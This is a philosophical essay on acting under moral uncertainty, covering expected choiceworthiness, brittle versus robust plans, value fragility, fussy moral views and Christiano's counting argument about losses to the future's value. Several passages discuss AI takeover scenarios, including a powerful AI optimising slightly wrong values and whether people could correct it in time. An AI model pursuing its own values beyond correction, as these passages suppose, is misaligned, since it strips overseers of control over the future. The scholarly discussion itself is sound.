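# Brittle plans and robust portfolios when one's values may be wrong

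## Choosing when you are unsure what is valuable

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or what has value, rather than about the facts. People have to act before they have settled which moral view is correct, and they may never settle it. One response is to back a plan that would be excellent on the view that seems most likely and nearly worthless on the others. Such a plan is brittle, meaning that it loses most of its value if the values behind it are somewhat wrong. Another response is to look for something that does fairly well on many views. Ethics and decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, both bear on whether brittle plans, and the moral views that favour them, deserve less weight than their probability alone gives them.

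### Values, facts and degrees of belief

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a woman called Alice who has £20 to spend. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the nets would do, she may not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Learning more about malaria will not settle that. Similarly, the members of a government weighing a carbon tax might agree on every forecast and still not know how to balance people alive now against people born later.

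In practice, the two kinds of ignorance are hard to separate. Someone who wonders whether chickens are persons, in whatever sense would make it wrong to eat them, may be unable to tell whether she lacks knowledge of what chickens experience or of what makes something a person. MacAskill and colleagues use this case to argue that the same method should apply to both. It does seem bizarre that, if different rules applied, she might have to find out which kind of doubt she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken, and that it might even be worth devoting considerable resources to finding out.

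Any such method needs a measure of doubt. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1. The claim can be that a certain moral view is right. A moral view is any theory or set of values that ranks outcomes or actions, such as total utilitarianism, which says that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. Moral views are necessarily true if they are true at all, but people can still give them probabilities, as they do with mathematical claims. For example, the thousandth decimal digit of π is fixed, but someone who has not worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

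A person's mixture is the set of moral views she finds plausible, along with her credence in each. This use of the word comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in the discussion under *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that "the less brittle parts of your mixture should dominate".

Most people's mixtures should probably be broader. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The studies used questions with checkable answers, so they apply to ethics only by analogy. But ethics is hard and thoughtful people disagree about it, so people are unlikely to be better calibrated there.

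### Averaging over moral views

The leading proposal for acting on a mixture is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of how good the option is on each moral view, weighted by credence:

EC(a) = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(a)

Here a is the option, pᵢ is the credence in view i, and vᵢ(a) is how good the option is on that view. If the facts are uncertain too, vᵢ(a) can be an average over possible outcomes, each scored by the standards of view i.

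In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins considers a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, which scores giving to a malaria charity at 1,000 and giving to family at 10. The winner has credence 0.6 in a view that stresses special obligations to relatives, which scores the charity at 40 and the family at 60. Weighted by credence, the charity averages 424 and the family 40, so the charity gets the money even though the winner thinks the family probably has the better claim.

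The obvious alternative, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to do whatever is best on the view one thinks most likely to be right. The lottery winner would then give to the family, however large the difference between the options is on the other view.

Many people seem to live by My Favourite Theory, but it has a technical weakness as well as an intuitive one. Suppose someone has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, on which benefits to the worse off count for more. She is unsure how much more, so she splits her 0.98 evenly among 98 slightly different versions, at 0.01 each. Utilitarianism is now her favourite theory, so she must follow it even though she is 98% confident it is false. One can try to repair this by grouping similar theories, but then the verdict depends on how one groups them.

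Gustafsson (2022), a former defender of the rule, raises a more damaging objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. In the example, a person is evenly split between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them by a small amount, ε, which is less than a quarter, but she does not know which one. After hearing it, she will choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory requires the 5-and-1 option whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is true, the argument has a chance of ½ + ε of favouring it, so the policy's expected value on that theory is (½ + ε) × 5 + (½ − ε) × 1, or 3 + 4ε. By symmetry, the expected value is the same on the second theory. Always taking the other option is worth 4 on each. If ε is 0.1, following My Favourite Theory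 has an expected value of only 3.4, so a person who keeps choosing the brittle option does worse in expectation by the standards of both theories. Averaging avoids this problem because it favours the option worth 4 each time.

Averaging can also select an option that is not the best on any view. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, a doctor called Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the woman yields 50 units of welfare, giving it all to the chimpanzee yields 100, and splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, treating only the woman is worth 50, treating only the chimpanzee is worth 0, and splitting the dose is worth 49. If it counts fully, the values are 50, 100 and 98. The averages are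 50, 50 and 73.5. Susan is certain that splitting the dose is slightly wrong, but doing anything else seems reckless.

Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect what we choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* groups Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden as externalists, who hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about non-moral facts, but not on her moral beliefs. Weatherson objects that someone guided by her moral credences makes a kind of fetish of rightness itself, when she should care about the people and things that matter. Harman argues that if moral beliefs settled what one ought to do, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does.

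If externalism is right, Susan ought to give the whole dose to one patient, and her doubt about which one doesn't change that. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is true in one sense of "ought". They add a second sense, which is about what a conscientious person would do without knowing the answer, and they see nothing fetishistic in caring both about patients and about whether one is treating them rightly. Susan seems to need the second sense, since she has to do something with the drug.

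Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* (2025), object that the dominant accounts demand too much and leave no room for acts that go beyond duty. In their own proposal, they keep the averaging but apply it to the preferences that morality permits a person to have.

### A brittle plan and a robust one

Suppose a donor is unsure which of three moral views is right and must choose between two plans. Plan B is brittle, while Plan R is robust, meaning that it achieves a good share of the possible value under many views.

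| | Credence | Plan B | Plan R |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| View 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| View 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.715 | 0.6 |

Plan B's average score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.715. Plan R averages 0.6, because it scores 0.6 on every view. If averaging is the right rule, the donor should choose Plan B.

Her answer depends on p, her credence in View 1, with the rest going to the other two views. Plan B's average is p + 0.05 × (1 − p), which equals Plan R's 0.6 when p is 0.55 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.58. Below that, Plan R has the higher average. A donor who began at 0.7 and then took other people's disagreement more seriously could switch to Plan R without adopting any principle about brittleness. My Favourite Theory has no such threshold. At credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 it still selects Plan B, although Plan B's average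 is then only 0.43.

Averaging therefore already takes brittleness into account. Plan B is worth 1 to someone certain of View 1, but the donor's 0.3 of doubt lowers that by 0.285, to 0.715. Plan R is worth 0.6 whatever her credences are. Plan B does stake nearly everything on one view, and the average reflects this. The dispute is over whether Plan B should be discounted further. A further discount would change the donor's choice only if it took more than 0.115 off Plan B, about a sixth of its expected value.

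Susan's case can be misleading here because her compromise gave up so little. Splitting the dose lost 1 unit out of 50 on one view and 2 out of 100 on the other. Plan R gives up 40 per cent of what Plan B achieves on View 1, and at the donor's credences it would have to score more than 0.715 on every view to come out ahead. Someone who accepts those credences and the plans' scores but still prefers Plan R has to reject plain averaging. That position is respectable, and MacAskill and colleagues are themselves open to a risk-averse rule, provided that the same rule governs uncertainty about facts.

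### Decision weight

Every figure in the table assumes that the three views share a scale, so that a gain of 0.4 on View 1 matters as much as a gain of 0.4 on View 2. MacAskill and Ord (2018) acknowledge in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined without some such comparison. The zero point of each view doesn't matter, since adding a constant to both plans' scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, but the size of the unit does. If a unit on Views 2 and 3 counted for twice as much as a unit on View 1, Plan B would average 0.73 and Plan R 0.78, and the donor should switch to Plan R. Any ratio above about 1.7 would justify the switch. Gustafsson observes that moral theories typically come with no way to convert between their units, and Hedden thinks this problem rules out averaging. The common scale is a stipulation for now and needs testing.

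With scale made explicit, the pull of each moral view on a choice has three factors:

decision weight = credence × scale × influence

Influence is how much the decision changes expected value according to that view. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, defines a similar quantity called disparity, the gap on a given theory between the best option and the average of the others. With only two plans, disparity is the difference between their scores. The donor's choice has an influence of 0.4 on View 1, in favour of Plan B, and of 0.55 on each of the other views, in favour of Plan R. With all scales set at 1, View 1 has a decision weight of 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. Views 2 and 3 each have a decision weight of 0.15 × 0.55, for a total of 0.165. The difference is 0.115, the same margin by which Plan B won under averaging. The formula gives the same result as averaging, but splitting the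 sum by view makes it easier to see where a disagreement lies.

Credence is a poor guide to how far a moral view sways a particular choice. A view held with credence 0.7 has no decision weight if the two plans do equally well on it. A view held with credence 0.01 would outweigh View 1 in the donor's choice if its unit counted for a hundred times as much as View 1's and its influence were 0.55. The product would then be 0.01 × 100 × 0.55 = 0.55, against 0.28 for View 1. Makins calls this effect swamping and counts it among the main problems for the averaging approach.

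By the same arithmetic, a special discount on View 1 would have to cut its decision weight from 0.28 to below 0.165, a little over 40 per cent, before the donor should prefer Plan R. This assumes the other views are left alone. Anyone who proposes a cut of that size needs a reason that credence, scale and influence do not already reflect. For instance, if the donor can do little to improve matters by the standards of View 1, then View 1's influence is already small, and a further discount would count the same fact twice.

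## Brittle plans, fussy views and fragile values

One possible reason for an extra discount is that value may be easy to lose, so a plan built on slightly mistaken values could achieve almost nothing. People who say this can mean three different things. One is that the plan is brittle, like the donor's Plan B. Another is that the moral view behind it is fussy, meaning that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value on that view. The third is value fragility, the claim that even if two moral views differ only slightly, a future that a powerful agent optimises very hard for one will be poor according to the other.

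Brittleness, fussiness and fragility can each occur without the other two. Suppose a donor is torn between the view that only a certain forest's survival matters and the view that only a certain language's survival matters. The forest and the language will probably both survive anyway, so neither view is fussy. A world run entirely for the forest could still have people who speak the language, so the values aren't fragile either. But giving all the money to the forest is a brittle plan, because it achieves nothing if only the language matters.

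On one view, a future has most of its possible value only if nobody ever tortures anyone again. This view is fussy because few futures are like that. Opening prisons to inspectors is still a good plan on this view and on many others. Two people might hold slightly different versions because they disagree about how much worse long torture is than short torture. Even under strong optimisation, they would favour the same kind of future, because the best future on both versions has no torture at all.

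Value fragility can occur on its own. Suppose that on one view pleasure is what matters, on another it is getting what one wants, and on both a healthy, prosperous population achieves nine-tenths of the possible value. If such populations are likely, neither view is fussy, and curing diseases is a robust plan. But an immensely powerful agent pursuing the last tenth of pleasure might replace everyone with beings who are in constant bliss and get nothing else they want.

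So evidence that similar values diverge under strong optimisation doesn't by itself show that an ordinary charity's plan is brittle, or that a fussy view deserves less weight.

### The debate over value fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave the idea its best-known statement in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in detail. He imagined a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky was not sure that this last mind is possible, and he allowed that some omissions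 would do less damage.

*In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays, has a shorter list: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thought that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. But he added that if an alien species had evolved just these few things, humans might want to be friends with it. That is a considerable concession, since such aliens could differ from us in many other ways.

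These examples all remove a whole component of value, which is an odd way of being slightly wrong, as Grace argued in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. She compared leaving consciousness out of a description of the good to leaving nostrils out of a description of a face. A person writing a definition by hand might do that, but a machine learning system that learns the concept from examples usually produces something very like a face. Grace also doubted that an AI would take over suddenly with its values fixed for ever. If its influence grew gradually, people could correct it, and the outcome would depend on whether they did so quickly enough. Many companies and political processes already have aims that depart from broad human values, and law and social pressure help to correct them. She suggested that even a somewhat misaligned future might strike us as a wondrous utopia, though not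 the best one imaginable.

The replies to Grace concentrated on what "slightly" means. John Wentworth answered that nobody knows the right measure of distance between values, and that two descriptions of the good that look almost identical to an AI may be disastrously different to a human. Rohin Shah thought that machine learning seems good at learning such measures. Wentworth replied that the concepts it learns are good for prediction but aren't necessarily ours, and that we couldn't check whether they matched. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee. Another commenter pointed out that when researchers search for the image that most activates part of a neural network, they tend to get noise and strange patterns. This seems to support Yudkowsky, because a concept that works on ordinary photographs can fail badly at the extremes.

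A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. Let u(x) be the true value of outcome x and let û(x) be an approximation that is never off by more than ε. If x* is the best outcome according to u, and x̂ is the best according to û, then

u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − ε ≥ û(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

If two views, measured on a common scale, differ by at most ε about the value of every outcome, an agent that optimises one loses at most 2ε by the other, however hard it optimises. Value fragility therefore cannot arise between views that nearly agree about every outcome. It can arise when views agree about familiar outcomes but disagree about strange ones, because strong optimisation tends to lead to strange outcomes. For example, a mind without boredom might agree with us about most of the lives people have actually led, but disagree about a life spent repeating one perfect hour for a billion years, which nobody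 has had the chance to live.

A later review of Grace's post concluded that the question "is value fragile?" is incomplete. Fragility measures sensitivity, so one has to specify which change in values one means and what process turns those values into outcomes. The same error might be harmless in a cautious agent that asks permission before doing anything irreversible, but ruinous if the agent never asks.

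Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, distinguished value fragility from several related claims. One is that people with slightly different psychologies would end up with different values after careful reflection. His best guess is that this is false, at least for small variations on a single person. Value fragility could still be true, since a wide range of people might converge on one set of values and yet find the results of optimising for slightly different values terrible. He also asked how much the extremity of the optimisation matters. Average and total utilitarianism, for instance, lead to similar choices when people pursue them mildly, and diverge only when people search a much wider range of options.

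Carlsmith also gives counterexamples. Someone who wants at least one paperclip would be content in a universe designed by a paperclip maximiser, although the maximiser would hate a universe with only one. People who mainly want to prevent suffering can be comparatively satisfied with a universe of rocks. An agent that gives some weight to other people's standards may also leave those people much of what they value, particularly if they don't need many resources. Carlsmith would not be surprised to find that the best futures according to various other humans are pretty great.

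Value fragility is therefore most plausible as a claim about what happens when an optimiser is very powerful and values diverge in unfamiliar situations. That might be a good reason to worry about a plan that fixes what such an optimiser will pursue, but it is a poor reason to worry about a donor choosing between bed nets and a restaurant meal, because nothing she can do with £20 will push the world to an extreme.

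### How fussiness is measured

A moral view can be fussy even if no one ever optimises for a rival. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that most plausible views are fussy. They assign a value of 1 to the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and 0 to human extinction with no worthwhile successor. A near-best future, or eutopia, is worth more than 0.9, and a mostly-great future more than 0.5.

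Gambles define the values between those of extinction and the best feasible future. For example, a future has a value of 0.3 if a guarantee of it is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that view, say below 1 per cent, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The more likely mostly-great futures are on a view, the more easygoing it is.

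The method requires a view to rank every pair of prospects and to obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the first requirement a very substantive assumption. The argument does not cover people who think certain futures are incomparable, or who reject the idea that a future can be impartially good at all.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances safely, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Someone with an easygoing view, who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose, would probably call this future mostly great and might not see how to improve it.

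Moorhouse and MacAskill list many things that could still be wrong with a society that seems good. Its population might be far too small. Its members might have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well, or might have banned the most valuable experiences as unnatural. They might own digital beings who deserve better, or have settled for their present values without much reflection. The inhabitants might never notice these flaws, since none of them need make the inhabitants unhappy.

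Today's world provides some evidence for this. On many religious views, most people follow the wrong faith. On pro-life views, the more than 70 million abortions each year are a catastrophe, and on cosmopolitan views so are the deaths of millions of children from easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that severe and non-obvious flaws are normal. The inference to a rich future is weaker than it looks, though, because wealth would remove some of these flaws, such as the preventable deaths, so their case depends on the flaws that would remain.

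### Value as a product of factors

One serious flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future if the future's value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with six factors, scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. A society of happy, free clones might have such a flaw if diversity matters enough.

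In the essay's toy model, the value of the future is the product of N factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so its expected value is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. A future at the 75th percentile is therefore worth about 7 per cent of one at the 99.9th.

The essay formally defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64 in this model. A mostly-great future must then score above 0.32, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures do. That makes the view fussy, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variants of the model show.

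| How the factors combine | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|
| Product of five independent factors | 0.6% |
| Product of five factors that always have the same score | 13% |
| Product of two independent factors | 16% |
| Average of five independent factors | 62% |

The independence assumption seems the most open to doubt. A society that thinks carefully about how to treat digital minds will probably also think carefully about population ethics, and a careless society may get both wrong. The factors would then be correlated, and great futures would be more common than the toy model implies. Whether value multiplies at all is a moral question on which people will disagree. It is natural to think that happiness is worth little in a life with no freedom, but less obvious that a shortage of beauty should reduce the value of everything else.

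### Linear views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that does not depend on the product model. They sort moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with resources. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce about twice the value, without limit.

Linear views are fussy for two reasons. The first is the number of galaxies our descendants could affect, which is about 20 billion. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Common-sense utopia, which stays within the solar system, would achieve much less still.

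The second is that the resources must go to the right use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are enormously better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern, and experiences may too. In one survey they cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. Such reports are weak evidence about minds nobody has built, but the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on them. If the typical use of a galaxy is less than half as good as the best use, filling every galaxy with the typical use still falls short of a mostly-great future.

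Adding an easily satisfied component to a linear view, such as a large fixed bonus for any free and happy society, doesn't make the view easier to satisfy unless the bonus is astronomical. The linear component grows with every galaxy and eventually makes up nearly all of the total value.

### Bounded views

On a bounded view, there is a limit to how good things can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that bounded views usually aren't easygoing, though they seem more likely to be than unbounded ones, since a modest civilisation might come close to the limit.

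Suppose first that the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is vast and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only by a tiny amount. Let V be a smooth bounded function, W the value that exists elsewhere and x humanity's contribution. When x is tiny compared with W, V(W + x) − V(W) is roughly V′(W) × x, which is proportional to x. In practice the view is linear, and therefore fussy. Under this kind of limit, how picky we should be about our own future depends, rather strangely, on whether aliens exist beyond the horizon.

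The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. If that limit is low enough for common-sense utopia to approach, the next question is how to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, contrasts two formulas. Separate aggregation applies one bounded function to the goods and another to the bads, then adds the results to get f(g) + h(b), where the second term is negative. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies a bounded function to the result to get f(g − b).

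Suppose f(x) is x ÷ (1 + x), and bads are counted in the same way with a minus sign. One option produces 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another produces 5 units of good and no bad. The second option is worth f(5), or about 0.83, on both formulas. On joint aggregation, the first option is worth f(10 − 1), or 0.9, so it is better. On separate aggregation, it is worth f(10) − f(1), or about 0.41, so it is much worse.

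The same numbers show why separate aggregation is fussy. If one unit is the amount of good in common-sense utopia, that utopia scores 0.5, which is the mostly-great threshold. A civilisation that fills the reachable universe gets almost 1 for its goods. If it also contains one star system's worth of bads, it loses 0.5, and ten such systems lower its score to about 0.09. The authors estimate that devoting one part in 10²² of its resources to bads is enough to keep it from being mostly great. If bads count for more than goods, as many people think, an even smaller share is enough.

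Joint aggregation avoids this, and it is the one combination that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept as probably easygoing, but they think it has serious faults. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of joy would be worth nothing, but adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great. If the view sets no limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view may favour human extinction. If it does set a limit, someone in an already terrible world might have to accept a gamble that could add any amount of further suffering. Because both bounded formulas measure the difference humanity makes, they can also rank one option above another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

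### The common-sense test

These objections are strong, but they rely largely on intuition, which also favours common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit this. They ask readers of the summary to compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their own intuition strongly favours the guarantee. A linear view favours the gamble, and they note that even a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future would be vastly more valuable than the guarantee.

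Turning down the 10 per cent gamble shows only that one values common-sense utopia at more than 0.1. To call it mostly great, one has to prefer it to a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. Many people would refuse the coin flip too, but some of them may refuse because they think it is wrong to risk everyone's life, not because of how they value the outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this distinction, since one can hope that a gamble happens and still think it would be wrong to choose it.

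They also explain why the intuition might be mistaken. People often believe that one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, then get used to it and want something else. Someone who grew up in common-sense utopia might likewise see much room for improvement. This is psychologically plausible, but it shows how satisfaction adapts, and our descendants could be restless even in a future that really was close to the best.

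An easygoing reader could reasonably reply that we should be at least as confident in refusing a one-in-100,000 gamble with everyone's future as in finding joint aggregation strange. If every tidy theory conflicts with some strong intuition, it may be right to spread one's credence and keep a fair amount on easygoing views. We can't judge how much credence fussy formulas deserve by counting them.

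Some of the published discussion concerns the classification's practical importance rather than its accuracy. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), a reader called Rafael accepts that most plausible views are fussy but doubts that society should aim for a narrow target it will probably miss. He would rather improve the institutions and habits that move society towards better futures, whatever those turn out to be. Moorhouse hopes the two approaches recommend similar things, since concentrating power looks bad on both. Rafael responds with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's warning that the nearest good future may lie in the opposite direction from the best one.

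Moorhouse also worries in the thread that scoring futures as fractions of the best one gives the wrong impression. A future could contain real joy and be far better than anything humanity has known, yet sound barren because it scores 0.00001 on this scale.

### Fewer robust plans

Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples suggest that the same futures often don't do well on all fussy views, which makes those views a bigger problem for robust plans.

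| Future | Could be near the best on | Could lose most value on |
|---|---|---|
| A vast population with modest welfare | The total view | Views that count only welfare above a critical level |
| Beings in permanent bliss, without autonomy or growth | Hedonism | Views that also value knowledge and friendship |
| Identical lives, each as good as possible | Views that simply add up welfare | Views that value diversity |
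| Most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve | Some environmentalist views | Views that favour flourishing lives over barren rock |

They conclude that there is often "no safe option", meaning no choice that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable views. Common-sense utopia is a partial exception. It does well on easygoing views and reasonably well on views with a low limit, but it is close to worthless on linear ones. Whether it is robust depends on how much credence one gives linear views and how one compares the scales of the different views.

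The donor's Plan R scored 0.6 on each of three moral views. Now suppose that she is choosing among whole futures, that all three views are fussy, and that the near-best future on each is nearly worthless on the other two. No single future can then score 0.6 on all three. A plan that gives each near-best future a one-in-three chance scores about 0.33 on every view. With her credences of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a plan that secures the near-best future on View 1 has an expected choiceworthiness of about 0.7. The brittle plan now leads by 0.37, compared with 0.115 against Plan R. If her credences were equal, the two plans would have the same expected choiceworthiness. The reviewer of Grace's post reports a related proof, for a standard model of sequential decisions, that an agent maximally uncertain about its true goal cannot guarantee that it will keep more than half of the achievable value.

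So if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, robustness is hard to achieve at the scale of whole futures. Christiano's remark that the less brittle parts of a mixture should dominate would also be less useful, because there may be few such parts.

Even when no particular future is robust, a plan can be if it makes people more likely to discover what matters and act on it. Suppose that a long period of open debate gave society an even chance of finding the right view and reaching its near-best future. That plan would score at least 0.5 on all three views, and with equal credence in each view it would beat the other two plans. Moorhouse and MacAskill caution that reflection can also go wrong. The first generation able to lock in its values might do so having hardly examined them, or a society terrified of moral error might become so overbearing that it stifled the freedom progress requires.

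Most decisions are also much smaller than a choice among whole futures. Preventing malaria can improve the world on a total view, a religious view and a view that prizes diversity, even though it leaves the world very far from the best feasible future on all three.

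## The argument that the less brittle views should dominate

Christiano's remark about the less brittle parts of a mixture came out of a disagreement over how much harm bad philosophy can do. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a short post on sudden technological change, suggests that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons is enough for a decisive advantage. A commenter replied that the United States probably had such an advantage after the Second World War and didn't press it, although the mathematician John von Neumann wanted a nuclear strike on Moscow before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. The commenter took this as an example of how much harm moral confusion can do. Americans gave up a great deal by holding back if their real values called for a first strike, or the threat of one. If their values didn't, taking von Neumann's advice could have been a terrible mistake.

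### The exchange about saving

Christiano accepted that failing to sort out values early would lose some of the future's value. He guessed 1 to 2 per cent per doubling, apparently of the economy, but this covered only the defects in the best available thinking. The commenter thought it left out much of the problem, because most people don't use the best available thinking, and powerful AI might let them act on their mistakes or make those mistakes permanent. The commenter added that even 1 per cent per doubling becomes substantial over tens of doublings. After fifty doublings, about 61 per cent of the value would remain at a 1 per cent loss per doubling, and about 36 per cent at a 2 per cent loss.

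The commenter then pointed out that everyone has to divide their resources between saving, spending on themselves and their families, and helping others, and asked whether someone with substantial moral uncertainty would be wrong to think that doing this poorly loses more than 10 per cent of the future's value. Christiano thought that 10 per cent was implausible, because philosophy is only one input into the decision, along with empirical facts and bargaining, and the decision is only one of a very large number of things that determine how well the future goes. If you lose 10 per cent on something like this, he wrote, you seem to be "going to lose all the value with pretty high probability". The less brittle parts of the mixture should therefore dominate.

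This did not persuade the commenter, who replied that, on one plausible view, the future's value depends mainly on how much of the universe ends up with people or AIs who put it to the best use. That depends largely on how much they save and invest compared with those whose values are wrong. A 10 per cent loss from poor decisions about saving would then be plausible whatever else matters. The commenter also asked what the sentence about brittle parts meant and how it was relevant. Christiano did not answer in the thread, but he returned to the reasoning in a later interview.

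### From the future's value to moral views

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (August 2019), the interviewers asked Christiano why his estimate of the risk from AI was lower than many other people's. Part of his answer was that "most things can't destroy the expected value of the future by 10%", because if 100 things could, there would be almost nothing left. The remainder would be about one part in 38,000. Christiano made the same point about losses of 20% when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in 2021. Ten losses of that size would leave about 11% of the value.

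This is a counting argument. Someone who expects the future to achieve at least half of its potential can believe in no more than six independent losses of 10 per cent, because a seventh would leave less than half. For someone who expects it to achieve at least a tenth, the limit is 21. If there are hundreds of candidates for such a loss, most of them must be smaller than 10 per cent.

The argument assumes that the future has a decent expected value, which a pessimist would deny. When Rohin Shah summarised the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, a reader asked why everyone was supposed to agree on that assumption. Another commenter answered by imagining fragile worlds, where 100 things each cut the value of the future by 10 per cent, and robust worlds, where nothing does. Robust worlds are then about 38,000 times as valuable, which the commenter cautiously rounded down to 10,000. They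 therefore tend to dominate, unless one is extremely confident of being in a fragile world or fragile worlds have vastly more value to lose. A pessimist can accept this version, since it requires only some chance that the world is robust.

The same comment extends the reasoning to moral uncertainty. If several moral views are plausible, those on which this world is a lost cause will "spend their influence on other worlds". The comment treats each view as having limited influence, so a person who wants to give a demanding view some share of her effort should save that effort for situations in which it could achieve something. Suppose that on one view she gives some weight to, a future is worthless if humans have ever driven a species to extinction. Because humans have already done so, nothing she does can make this future good on that view, and she may as well let her other views decide.

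### The argument in five steps

These discussions can combine into a single argument about moral views. Here, a brittle view is one on which value depends on many separate things going right, so it is a fussy view.

1. On a brittle view, the value of the future depends on many factors of similar importance, and people will probably get each of them somewhat wrong.
2. The losses from these mistakes multiply.
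3. Anyone who holds a brittle view should therefore expect the future to achieve almost none of the value that is possible on that view.
4. So little is at stake on a brittle view in what people do now.
5. So the robust views in a person's mixture should guide her choice.

The robust views dominate more as the number of losses grows. Suppose a person gives even odds to a robust world, with a value of 1, and a fragile world that would also have a value of 1 if nothing went wrong. The table shows what happens as the fragile world suffers more independent losses of 10 per cent.

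| Number of losses | Value left in the fragile world | Robust world's share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 99.997% |

With 100 losses, the robust world would still account for 99.7 per cent of the expected value even if the person's credence in it fell to 1 per cent. For the two worlds to contribute equally, she would have to be about 38,000 times as confident in the fragile world as in the robust one. With ten losses, she would have to be only a little under three times as confident. The word "dominate" therefore exaggerates the results at the top of the table, though it is fair for those at the bottom.

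The same calculation applies to moral views if we replace the robust world with an easygoing view and the fragile world with a fussy one, and give the best future on each view a value of 1. Giving both the same value is harder to justify for views than for worlds, because we can measure both worlds by one set of values, whereas the fussy view may have a much larger scale than the easygoing one.

### Whether the losses multiply

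A 10 per cent loss can be either a certain loss of a tenth of the value, as when a society is bound to get something slightly wrong, or a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. A hundred losses of the first kind leave 0.000027 of the value if each takes a tenth of what the others have left. Christiano's estimates for AI were closer to the second kind. He told Filan that they averaged over success and failure, and that a complete failure to make AI systems do what people want would lose close to 100 per cent of the value.

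The expected value of such a gamble depends heavily on whether the dangers are independent, even if the probability of each one stays the same. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all 100 is 0.9 to the power of 100, or 0.000027 again. If they are perfectly correlated, they all strike together one time in ten and otherwise none of them strikes, so the expected value is 0.9, the same as if there were only one danger.

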